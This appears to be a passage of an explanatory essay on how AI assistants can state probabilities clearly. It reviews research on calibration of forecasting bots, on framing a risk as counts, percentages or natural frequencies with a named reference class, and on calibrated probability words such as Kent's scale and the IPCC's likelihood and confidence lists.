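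These results concern overall accuracy, which is not the same as calibration. Two forecasters can have equal Brier scores even if one is better calibrated and the other is better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) scored four models on 104 matches, measuring calibration, betting profit and the ability to recognize past errors separately. Models that did well on one measure did not necessarily do well on the others.

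Developers can improve calibration by correcting a model's probabilities after it makes a forecast. One method, Platt scaling, fits a curve relating past probabilities to outcomes and uses it to correct new ones. If events given 90% have happened only 80% of the time, a new 90% becomes roughly 80%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also used statistical corrections and matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, although the researchers tested it on questions whose outcomes were already known. These results apply to the corrected probabilities, so a chatbot that gives users its uncorrected estimate can't cite them.

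Success on public questions may also depend on having a market price, which doesn't exist for a private question like the one about the woman's café. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, which is already a good estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems would presumably lose less without the price, because they have search tools that the baseline models lacked.

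The operator of a specialised system could probably cite an accurate track record on public questions. Some ForecastBench entries have answered thousands of market questions, enough to check their forecasts near 30% separately. A single tournament has too few questions for that check. Metaculus scored bots on 297 questions in spring 2026. Even if all of them had been yes-or-no questions spread evenly over ten probability levels, each level would have had about 30 questions, and the observed frequency of "yes" at the 30% level would have had a typical error of 8 percentage points.

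None of these evaluations would justify a general assistant in telling users who ask about cafés, family lawsuits or job applications that "about 3 in 10 of the events I give 30% happen." Until somebody collects the outcomes of its forecasts, that statistic would be invented. Its developer could save the forecasts and ask users later what happened, but owners of failed cafés may be less likely to reply.

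### Mistaking a chance of winning for a share of the vote

Even a well-calibrated forecast of a unique event can mislead. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 people in the United States a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Each person was randomly assigned to see a candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. Everyone then estimated the two numbers.

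The two kinds of projection came from the same simulated polls, in which 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. A small lead can give a candidate a high chance of winning because that chance depends on how uncertain the polls are. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) gives the example of a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points. A tie is one standard error below that, so the candidate has an 84% chance of winning.

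| What people saw | Average vote share they expected | Average chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide, and some had mistaken that chance for a share of the vote. Of those who saw only a chance, 8.6% gave a vote share within about one percentage point of it, compared with 0.6% of those who saw only a vote share. Like the psychiatrist's patients, the people who made this mistake applied the percentage to the wrong class, in this case voters.

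This mistake explains only part of the 8-point gap in the table. If 8% of people had answered 87% instead of about 56%, the average would have risen by only 2.5 points. Others must have inferred a big lead from a high chance. Westwood and colleagues also report that 38% of participants gave the same number for both questions. That probably overstates the confusion, because 17% of participants answered 50% to both and may have been unsure.

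In a second study, 1,171 people played a game in which voting for their team cost $1, a win paid $2 and a loss cost $2. They saw both the vote share and the chance of winning. When the chance was 20 points from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of vote share. But the estimated effects per percentage point were similar (0.17 for the chance and 0.13 for the vote share), and the vote share varied over a narrower range, which made its effect harder to detect.

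The study drew strong criticism before the journal published it. Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that its participants were underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman could not see where Silver got this, but the table supports Silver on one point, because people who saw an 87% chance put it at only 69.9% when asked. They still expected a much bigger victory than people who saw the vote share, so the criticism doesn't overturn the main result.

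Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, pointed out that vote shares also mislead, because people who see them underestimate the chance of winning. He and Shen found no significant effect on intentions to vote among 854 people. Westwood's team replied that people can say they will vote without giving anything up, and that 93% of participants in their first study said they would. Gelman concluded that the two teams agreed about the misperception, but he remained unsure about turnout. That seems right, since neither a one-dollar game nor a stated intention is much like an election.

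An assistant that gives a candidate's chance of winning should also give the expected vote share. Only 2.1% of people who saw both repeated the chance as the vote share. Westwood and colleagues also mention a wording in which a candidate with an 85% chance wins 850 out of 1,000 repeats of the election. This wording should make people less likely to mistake the chance for a vote share, but the repeats are imaginary, so the 85% is still a degree of belief.

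### Four ways to answer

An assistant can answer the woman with the café in four main ways. The figures below are invented.

| Approach | Possible answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the record | "I estimate 30%. Of the last 200 new businesses to which I gave 30%, 58 were still open after three years." | The record usually doesn't exist |
| Give loose analogies | "After three years, 50 of 100 new cafés, 35 of 100 leisure businesses and 20 of 100 games shops in your region were still open." | She may choose the analogy she likes best |
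| Give a range with reasons | "I'd guess 20–40%. Your rent is low, but the town has only 8,000 people." | She can't tell what the range covers |
| Decline to give a number | "I can't estimate this usefully. It depends mostly on how many regular customers you can attract." | She may supply a worse number herself |

The record is the best support for a number if it meets the conditions above, but most assistants will have to use something else. Loose analogies are usually the next best choice because other people can check each rate. They also show how much the answer depends on which comparison is used, which an average of 35% would hide. As with any other reference class, the assistant should choose the analogies before looking up their rates.

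There is some evidence that analogies also help the forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a survey of 39 bot makers in which 34% of the prize winners had their bots look up similar questions with known answers, while none of the others did. Among the winners, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. These are correlations in a small group, and better bot makers may use more techniques of every kind.

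A range can be useful when the analogies suggest different probabilities, but the assistant has to explain what it means. "20–40%" could be the spread of the analogies, the spread of several forecasters' opinions or the assistant's own uncertainty. It can also describe betting prices, although few lay users will read it that way. In that sense, someone who gives this range would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the café survives, would sell that ticket for 40 cents or more, and would refuse to trade at prices in between.

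The reasons often matter more than the ends of the range, because the user may know that one of the reasons is wrong. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and three AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons. A reader can see whether the systems disagree about the facts or only about how much weight to give them.

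Declining to give a probability is the honest choice when the analogies range from 5% to 90% and there is no reason to favour either end. But without a number, a hopeful owner may overestimate her café's chances, just as members of the German public greatly overestimated the chance of a thunderstorm when the forecast gave no number. Before declining, the assistant can ask how likely success must be for her to go ahead. If she would open the café at anything above 15%, all three analogies lead to the same decision, and she may not need a more exact number.

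## Writing the class of cases into the sentence

An assistant that has chosen a suitable reference class still has to write a sentence that a lay user will read correctly. "You have a 35% chance of needing another operation" leaves out the group of patients the figure describes and the number of years it covers. Most research on such wording comes from health communication, and health is also a common topic for users of AI assistants. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of American adults had used general-purpose chatbots for health information or advice in the past year.

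### Counts, percentages and chances

A *frequency statement* gives a probability as a count out of a stated total, such as "3 out of 10 patients". Gigerenzer and Galesic recommend frequency statements because they "always refer to a class". They give the example of a website that told men they had a 40% to 90% chance of retrograde ejaculation (semen entering the bladder) after surgery to remove the prostate. Like the Prozac patients, a man could take this as a share of his own sexual acts. The wording "between 40 and 90 of every 100 men who have this operation" prevents that reading because it states that the count is of men.

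Their Berlin survey shows the problem but doesn't test whether frequency statements fix it, because no respondent saw one. They found only one earlier study in the medical literature that examined the ambiguity.

Naming the class may matter more than writing the probability as a count. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, considers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" and the same sentence with "10% of" instead of "10 in 100" clearer than "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The last version leaves out the people and the period that the other two name.

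A count can also leave out the class. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* recommends "a one in five chance" over "a 20% chance", but a patient could still wonder whether that means one in five people or one in five nights. Another of its examples avoids this by specifying three of every ten people who use the drug. So Gigerenzer and Galesic's "always" is true only if the writer says what makes up the total.

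### What the format reviews found

The largest collection of evidence on format comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that reviewed experiments on presenting health numbers to lay people. It found 316 articles about probabilities published up to 2020. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed the findings on single probabilities in a two-part paper, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format*. Part 1 covers 218 findings about how well people find, remember, compare and calculate with them. Part 2 covers 466 findings, mostly about how large or worrying a probability seems and what people then intend to do.

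The table gives the results that matter most for writing a sentence. An *icon array* is a grid of symbols, some coloured to show how many people are affected.

| Choice | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, count or "1 in X", for finding or remembering the number | Conflicting (6 findings) | Insufficient |
| Percentage, count or "1 in X", for calculating | Conflicting (11 findings) | Insufficient |
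| Percentage or count, for how likely the event seems | No difference in 5 of 6 findings | Strong |
| "1 in X" instead of a percentage or count | Event seems likelier or more worrying in 16 of 22 findings | Strong |
| Same total for two risks instead of different totals | More accurate calculations in 4 of 4 findings | Strong |
| Adding a full icon array to a count, for how likely or worrying the event seems | No difference in 9 of 10 findings | Strong |
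| Adding a full icon array to a number, for finding or remembering it | Conflicting (5 findings) | Insufficient |

Percentages therefore do about as well as counts when the reader only has to take in one number. Some reviews claim more for counts. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, which advises doctors on explaining the risk of broken bones, says that "X out of 100 people like you" is consistently easier to understand than a percentage, but the findings in the table don't show a consistent advantage.

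Assistants should avoid the "1 in X" format. People tend to see "1 in 10" as a bigger risk than "10%" or "10 in 100", and Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that the format also affects health behaviour or intentions. Switching to "1 in 10" can therefore make someone more worried without giving them new information. The format also makes risks awkward to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk, so 1 in 40 is smaller than 1 in 20. "25 in 1,000" and "50 in 1,000" are easier to compare.

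The evidence on the size of the total is weaker. In one small experiment, people remembered risks better when the total was 100 or 1,000 than when it was 5,000 or 10,000, mainly because they forgot the larger totals. A well-known pair of experiments found that people's feelings about a risk depended more on the number affected than on the total, which would make "200 of 1,000" more worrying than "20 of 100". Most other experiments that varied the total found no such effect on how likely an event seemed. A sensible default is to use 100 throughout an answer and switch every figure to 1,000 if any would otherwise be a fraction of a person.

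An icon array that shows only the affected people makes a risk seem larger than the number alone does, while a full array of 100 figures tends to make it seem smaller. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for the second effect as strong, which seems generous because 5 of the 12 findings showed no difference. There is better evidence for using human figures instead of blocks, since they made the numbers easier to remember in both experiments that compared the two.

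The outcomes in these reviews don't include what readers think the number is a share of. A parent who believes that 4% of antidepressant pills are faulty can still find the 4% on the page, remember it a week later and say that it is more than 2%. The reviews are good evidence about how to write a number whose class is already clear, but they can't settle whether naming the class prevents misreading. The most direct evidence on that is still the rain study in which naming the class helped only if the forecast also named the area.

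### When two classes change places

A sentence can name its class clearly and still mislead a reader who mistakes that class for another, which happens easily with medical tests. Suppose 1,000 people attend a screening programme and 10 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 9 of those 10 and for 89 of the 990 people without the disease.

| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
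| Test positive | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Test negative | 1 | 901 | 902 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

"9 of the 10 people with the disease test positive" (90%) and "9 of the 98 people who test positive have the disease" (about 9%) are both true and describe the same nine people. Someone who has just tested positive needs the second statement, because they know they are one of the 98 but not whether they are one of the 10. If an assistant says only that the test "detects 90% of cases", that person may conclude that they are 90% likely to be ill.

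The counts in the table are *natural frequencies*, which come from following one group of people and counting how many fall into each category. They make the second figure easy to calculate, since it is just 9 / (9 + 89). With percentages, the same problem says that 1% of people have the disease, that 90% of those with it test positive and that 9% of those without it do too. The calculation then requires Bayes's rule:

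(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.092, or about 9%

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, explains why the percentages are harder to use than the counts. The 90% applies only to people with the disease and the 9% only to people without it, so neither reflects how rare the disease is. The reader has to multiply each percentage by the share of people in that group, whereas the counts already include this information.

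Natural frequencies are only one kind of frequency statement. "20 of every 100 patients had nausea" is a frequency statement but not a natural frequency, because it isn't part of a set of counts like the one in the table. Mixing up the two has made research findings seem to conflict. In 2011, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarizes medical evidence, concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. A trial published the same year seemed to find the opposite, but it tested simple frequency statements about the benefits and harms of drugs. The two results are compatible, because a single count doesn't save the reader any calculation.

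Natural frequencies help people calculate what a test result means, but most people still get it wrong. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that 24% of participants solved such problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that many people who fail convert the counts back into probabilities, which makes the problem hard again. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, a study of 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

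The wording around the numbers also matters. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults. One problem was about a prenatal test for Down syndrome. Of every 10,000 pregnant women, 15 are carrying a child with the condition, and 12 of those 15 test positive, as do 799 of the other 9,985. The correct answer is that 12 of the 811 women who test positive, or about 1.5%, are carrying a child with Down syndrome.

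The standard version of the problem said "12 of every 15 such women". The improved version repeated the full description of the 15 women and introduced the 799 with "In addition to those 12 women", a cue that the two numbers should be added. It also used shorter sentences and a clearer question. Natural frequencies produced more correct answers than single-event probabilities, but only with the improved wording. Sirota and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the clearer description of the statistics, including which class each number refers to. This is a reason for an assistant to repeat "people who test positive" in full instead of writing "of these" or "such people".

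Naming a class without giving counts helps less with this kind of calculation. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes two studies in which people did no better with percentages of a group than with single-event probabilities. However, a later reanalysis of one of the studies found fewer correct answers when the problem was about an individual.

Percentages can work better than counts when the reader has to apply the result to a group of a different size. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* found that people in this situation did better when the question asked for a probability. A clinic manager who expects 500 positive results can calculate 9% of 500 more easily than she can scale up "9 of 98".

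In all of these experiments, people had to do the calculation themselves. An assistant can do it for them, and Ancker and colleagues note that experts widely consider it poor practice to leave calculations to patients. The share of users who would understand "9 of the 98 people who test positive have the disease" is probably much higher than 24%, but these experiments didn't measure it.

The assistant also has to check that the 98 are the right group to compare the user with. They came to a screening programme, where the disease is rare. Suppose instead that 1,000 people take the test because they have symptoms, and 200 of them have the disease. If the test works equally well, 180 of those 200 test positive, as do 72 of the other 800. Of the 252 people who test positive, 180, or 71%, have the disease. An assistant that doesn't know why the user took the test should ask before it gives either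 figure.

### How a class can steer the reader

Courts face the same swap with DNA evidence. Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a bloodstain, and 1 in 1,000 people who didn't leave the stain would also match. In a city of two million people, about 2,000 others would match, so the match alone is weak evidence that the suspect left the stain. It doesn't mean the suspect has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent.

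Jonathan Koehler, an American researcher on law and psychology, tested how the wording of forensic match statistics affects people acting as jurors. In experiments published in 2001, participants found a match more persuasive when the statistic was about the suspect, who would have a 0.1% chance of matching if he were not the source. The same probability persuaded them less when it was about a population, as in "1 in 1,000 people in Houston would match". Koehler's explanation is that the population wording makes people think of others who could have left the stain.

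Naming the population is more informative in this case, because jurors need to consider who else could have left the stain. But it also lets lawyers steer jurors by choosing which population to name. A defence lawyer could say that more than 300,000 people in the United States would match, although very few of them could have been at the scene. A prosecutor could name only the few hundred residents of the suspect's neighbourhood, where probably nobody else would match.

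Writers face the same choice with health statistics. Ancker and colleagues describe an experiment in which a given number of deaths made a risk seem greater when it was a larger fraction of a smaller group. Readers are right to respond this way, because the rate in the smaller group is higher. If 50 cyclists die in a year, a writer can describe that as 50 in a million residents or 50 in 10,000 regular cyclists, but only the second is much use to someone deciding whether to cycle to work.

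An assistant can avoid most of this by choosing the class before it looks at the rate, as in the knee example. Describing the class fully also helps, because a user who reads "people in the United States" can object that most of them were nowhere near the scene.

### Four sentences rewritten

The sentences below add a class, a time window and a comparison. The knee figures are from Bayliss and colleagues, and the others are invented.

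| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow." | "On 3 of every 10 days with this forecast, it rains in central Leeds between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. On the other 7 it stays dry there. The average for this month is 5 wet days in every 10." |
| Side effect | "You have a 20% chance of nausea." | "In the manufacturer's trial, 20 of every 100 adults who took this medicine had nausea at least once in the first 12 weeks. So did 8 of every 100 who took a dummy pill." |
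| Knee operation | "You have a 35% chance of needing another operation." | "About 35 of every 100 men who have a knee replaced at 50–54 need another operation on it during their lifetime. You may also see a figure of 4 in 100, which covers only the first ten years and mostly older patients." |
| Test result | "Your test was positive, and it detects 90% of cases." | "About 9 of every 100 people who test positive in this screening programme have the disease at the time of the test. Among everyone screened, the figure is 1 of every 100." |

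In the rain forecast, stating the class rules out two misreadings, that it will rain for 30% of the hours or over 30% of the region. From the time window, someone with evening plans can see that the forecast doesn't cover the evening. The seven dry days remind readers that it may not rain at all, and the monthly average shows that tomorrow is likely to be drier than usual. The sentence is true only if the forecasts are calibrated.

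For the side effect, stating the class makes it clear that the 20 are people, and "at least once in the first 12 weeks" means that they weren't necessarily ill the whole time. The comparison changes the meaning most, because 8 of every 100 people had nausea without the drug, so the drug probably accounts for only about 12 of the 20 cases.

The antidepressant announcement that Gigerenzer and Galesic criticize included a 2% chance for children on a dummy pill as a comparison. It would be clearer to write that about 4 of every 100 children who took antidepressants in the trials had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 of every 100 who took a dummy pill. The announcement doesn't include the length of the trials, so an assistant would have to look that up or tell the user that it lacks this information.

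A comparison can also leave the class unclear. *Communicating study results to our patients* discusses an operation for a broken collarbone that reduces the risk of the bone failing to heal by 79%. Surgeons have to operate on nine people to prevent one failure. Together, these figures imply that the bone fails to heal in about 14 of every 100 people without the operation and 3 of every 100 with it. The 79% applies only to the 14 whose bone would fail to heal without the operation, but a patient might think that the operation helps 79 of every 100 people.

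In the knee example, a woman or a 70-year-old man can see from the reference class that the figure of 35 doesn't apply to them. The time window and the comparison keep the figures of 35 and 4 from seeming to contradict each other.

In the test result, the class prevents the swap. "At the time of the test" separates having the disease now from developing it later. A positive result makes the disease about nine times as likely as before, so a follow-up test is worthwhile even though most people with a positive result are healthy. Without that comparison, users might take "9 of every 100" as a reason to ignore the result. Both figures are out of 100 so that users can compare them directly.

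### Length, "people like you" and personal answers

A drawback of these sentences is their length. The one about the knee has 42 words instead of 9. The full wording is for numbers that could change what the user does. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can manage with "30%", because the common misreadings hardly change that decision.

An answer with several numbers can also state the class once:

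Of every 100 adults who took this medicine for 12 weeks:
- 20 had nausea
- 10 had headaches
- 2 had a rash

This is shorter than three separate sentences, and all the totals match. The list should include a note that one person can appear on more than one line. Otherwise, users may add the numbers and conclude that 32 people had a side effect, when the actual number could be anywhere from 20 to 32.

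A second objection is that "people like you", which *Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends, may be false. The man with the new knee might take it to mean slim, careful men who cycle to work, but the figure covers every man who had the operation at 50–54. The phrase sounds personal and leaves users to guess how those people are like them. It is better to name the characteristics the figure takes into account, then any important ones it doesn't, as in "This figure doesn't take your weight or type of implant into account."

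Users may still say that they asked about themselves, not about 100 other people. Wanting a personal answer is reasonable, but tailoring a risk to the individual doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* compared generic and tailored risks, presented either in words alone or in words and numbers. People estimated tailored risks less accurately than generic ones when they saw only words, but tailoring made no difference to accuracy when they also saw numbers. Adding numbers had a large effect (partial η² = 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1), and people who saw only words overestimated the risks more.

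Users' requests are also an unreliable guide to what they will understand. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) point out in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* that people don't always prefer the information they understand best. Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence about which formats patients prefer, so we have little reason to expect one wording to please everyone.

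An assistant can add that nobody can predict what will happen to one person. Ancker and colleagues reviewed three findings in which such explanations didn't change how likely or worrying a risk seemed. They grade this evidence as moderate in one table and weak in another, so we can't be certain the caveat is harmless. It may also have had no effect because people ignored it.

The best answer probably describes the group first and then the person. After the sentence about 100 men, the assistant could write, "Nobody can tell whether you will be one of the 35. Unless your surgeon knows something that changes the figure, 35% is a reasonable estimate of your own risk." The second sentence contains a single-event probability, but the user already knows that it comes from the group.

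## Using words such as "likely" and tying them to numbers

An assistant can write "Nausea is unlikely with this medicine" instead of a longer sentence about how many patients in 100 get nausea. A *probability word* such as "unlikely" or "probably" reads naturally and doesn't suggest more precision than the assistant has. But readers attach very different numbers to the same word. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to solve this with *calibrated language*, a published list that ties each word to a range of probabilities. Such a list can narrow down how large a probability is without specifying what the probability refers to.

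### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the other man, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

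Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were in between, though all of them had approved the same sentence. It was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had spent five months agreeing on words without agreeing on what they meant.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to draw up a table. Their first version started from 11 phrases and assigned odds to each. They abandoned it because the evidence was rarely good enough to justify such fine distinctions, and readers would have missed them anyway. The second version started from the numbers and had five levels between certainty and impossibility:

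- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

The table has a gap between its lowest level, which ends at about 12%, and the next, which starts at about 20%, so it has no word for a 15% chance.

Kent kept "possible" off the scale. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they can't estimate. He also wanted them to use it without an adjective, because "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" imply odds without stating them. He pointed out that in a race between ten horses, it is possible for any of them to win, however poor its chances.

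Kent also noticed a problem with phrases like "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives 56%. He ruled that "likely" alone should express the odds. "I think it's likely" is ambiguous in the same way when an assistant writes it, since "I think" could be politeness or a statement of confidence in the answer.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted the table. One accused him of giving language a false precision through artificial definitions. The poets also argued that many people read loosely and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent said he deplored this but admitted it was true. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

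### How far apart readers are

Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz later combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that Mosteller and Youtz found different groups of people broadly agreed about most of them.

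Two groups, such as doctors and students, may give "unlikely" the same average probability even if the members of each group differ widely. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. Because the word is vague, readers' attitudes and the context can also affect the number they choose.

The main exception in Mosteller and Youtz's review was "possible". Some people put it near zero and others near 50%, so the average of about 37% describes few of them. Kent had already noticed that people use the word both for anything that isn't impossible and for something with a fairly low probability. Someone who uses it in the first sense and has to give a number may well choose 50% to mean "I can't tell".

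People also don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. In the human data used by Petridis and colleagues, the average percentages for the two words add up to 85 rather than 100. If "likely" means 70% to someone, for instance, "unlikely" might mean 15% rather than 30%. Kent warned writers about the same problem. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound much less worrying than the writer intends.

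### The same word on different lists

Intelligence agencies eventually adopted lists like the one Kent wanted. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, ties seven levels of probability to numerical ranges and strongly encourages analysts not to mix terms from different levels. The British government has a similar "probability yardstick". The best-known list outside intelligence comes from the IPCC, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. IPCC authors follow the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

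The table compares the four lists. The figures are percentages, and Kent's ranges come from his central values and margins.

| Expression or nearest equivalent | Kent | US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99 | 95–99 | 95–100 | 99–100 |
| Very likely, highly likely | 87–99 | 80–95 | 80–90 | 90–100 |
| Likely, probable | 63–87 | 55–80 | 55–75 | 66–100 |
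| About even | 40–60 | 45–55 | – | 33–66 |
| Realistic possibility | – | – | 40–50 | – |
| Unlikely | 20–40 | 20–45 | 25–35 | 0–33 |
| Very unlikely, highly unlikely | – | 5–20 | 10–20 | 0–10 |
| Remote, exceptionally unlikely, almost certainly not | 2–12 | 1–5 | 0–5 | 0–1 |

A 15% chance is "very unlikely" under the American intelligence standard but "unlikely" under the IPCC's. Kent accepted "virtually certain" for a probability of about 93%, but the IPCC requires at least 99%. The British term "realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possibility" with an adjective, although it has a defined numerical range, which "serious possibility" lacked.

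The IPCC's ranges also overlap, which is unusual. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so it includes "very likely" and "virtually certain". Authors can use a stronger word when the evidence supports one, but a reader who sees "likely" can't rule out 95%. On the American list, "likely" means at most 80%. An assistant that passes on an official finding should therefore say whose list the word comes from.

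### The IPCC's separate scale for confidence

The IPCC separates how probable an outcome is from how well researchers have established a finding. *Likelihood* is the probability in the table. *Confidence* is a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high". To choose it, the authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate how far the evidence and experts agree as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement leads to high confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could rate the same combination differently.

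The choice between the scales depends on how much the authors know:

- If they understand the process poorly, they report only the ratings for evidence and agreement.
- If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they state their confidence.
- If they can give a range of values, they add its likelihood when possible, and otherwise state only their confidence.
- If they can determine a probability, they state the likelihood. Their confidence should then be high or very high, so they don't need to mention it.
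- If they know the full distribution of possible values, they publish that.

Mastrandrea and colleagues add that writers must not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, and that an overwhelmingly supported finding may need no qualifier. If writers have enough information to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, they should preferably use the numbers instead of a word from the list.

The note also states that confidence is not a probability. Earlier, in the IPCC's 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. That definition could be checked, since about eight of every ten findings with that label should have turned out to be right. The new one can't be checked this way, but it also doesn't imply a number that the authors may have had no way of working out.

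An AI assistant's *stated confidence* is a probability, so "high confidence" in its answer doesn't mean the same thing as "high confidence" in an IPCC report. To avoid a related confusion, the American directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, since readers can blend the two when they read "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* recounts criticism that IPCC authors applied their scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

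The IPCC had not updated the note when Janzwood wrote in 2020, and it still appears to be in force. The current assessment cycle began in 2023, and the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for a February workshop, still cites the 2010 note for how authors qualify their findings. It also mentions a working paper, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), which outlines ways to supplement the note with methods that other fields use to grade evidence.

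The workshop document, which the IPCC has not endorsed, also lists assigning likelihood and confidence ratings among the things that AI "cannot do". Its reason is that the ratings require human judgement about the quality of evidence and knowledge that experts may not have published. This claim is about judging evidence, which is much harder than choosing a suitable word for a number somebody else has supplied.

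### What readers make of the official words

The IPCC's list works only if readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and assign numbers to the probability words. Their answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even when they had the list in front of them.

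In 2014, David Budescu and other colleagues reported a much larger study with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages. Readers generally placed the words closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as too low a probability and "very unlikely" as too high. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average for "very unlikely" as 41%, while the IPCC's upper limit is 10%.

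An average answer of 41% for "very unlikely" does not show that the typical reader thinks the phrase means 41%. Large errors near the bottom of a scale can only go upward, so careless answers raise the average. Some readers given a sentence that begins "It is very unlikely that" may also have reported how sure the scientists are that the event did not happen, and answered 90%. If six in ten readers said 10% and four in ten said 90%, the average would be 42%. This explanation is a guess, but it shows how readers who misunderstand which event the number refers to could appear to misunderstand the phrase.

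Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that for the most extreme words, printing the range beside the word doubled the share of readings that matched the guidelines. Adding the range also led readers in different countries and languages to interpret the words more similarly. This is valuable for an assistant with users all over the world, because translators may have no exact equivalent for a word like "likely" but can leave "66–100%" unchanged.

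The numeric range has to appear right next to the word. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American directive's list on 924 people. When the text contained only the words, an average of 32% of interpretations matched the official ranges. Adding the range in brackets after each word raised this to 66%. Letting people click to open the full list or hover over a word to see its range brought no substantial improvement. Explaining a chatbot's vocabulary on a help page would therefore probably help few users.

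About a third of readings missed the range (66% matched it), even though it was printed in the same sentence. Some people who matched it may have just copied a number from the page, as many people explained a rain forecast by restating it. These experiments measured whether readers learned how large the probability was, but not whether they could say what would count as the event happening.

Another approach is to fit the list to its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists from the meanings people already gave to the words. Readers understood these lists better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. This makes sense, since readers have less to learn when a list matches ordinary usage. Individual differences remain, though, because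 no single range fits both the person who reads "unlikely" as 5% and the one who reads it as 50%.

Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors print a numerical range with each probability word and narrow it when the data allow. If "likely" normally means 60–85%, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)" for a particular finding. The numbers then give most of the information, but the word still helps readers who prefer words and shows at a glance whether the estimate is above or below 50%.

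### How language models use the words

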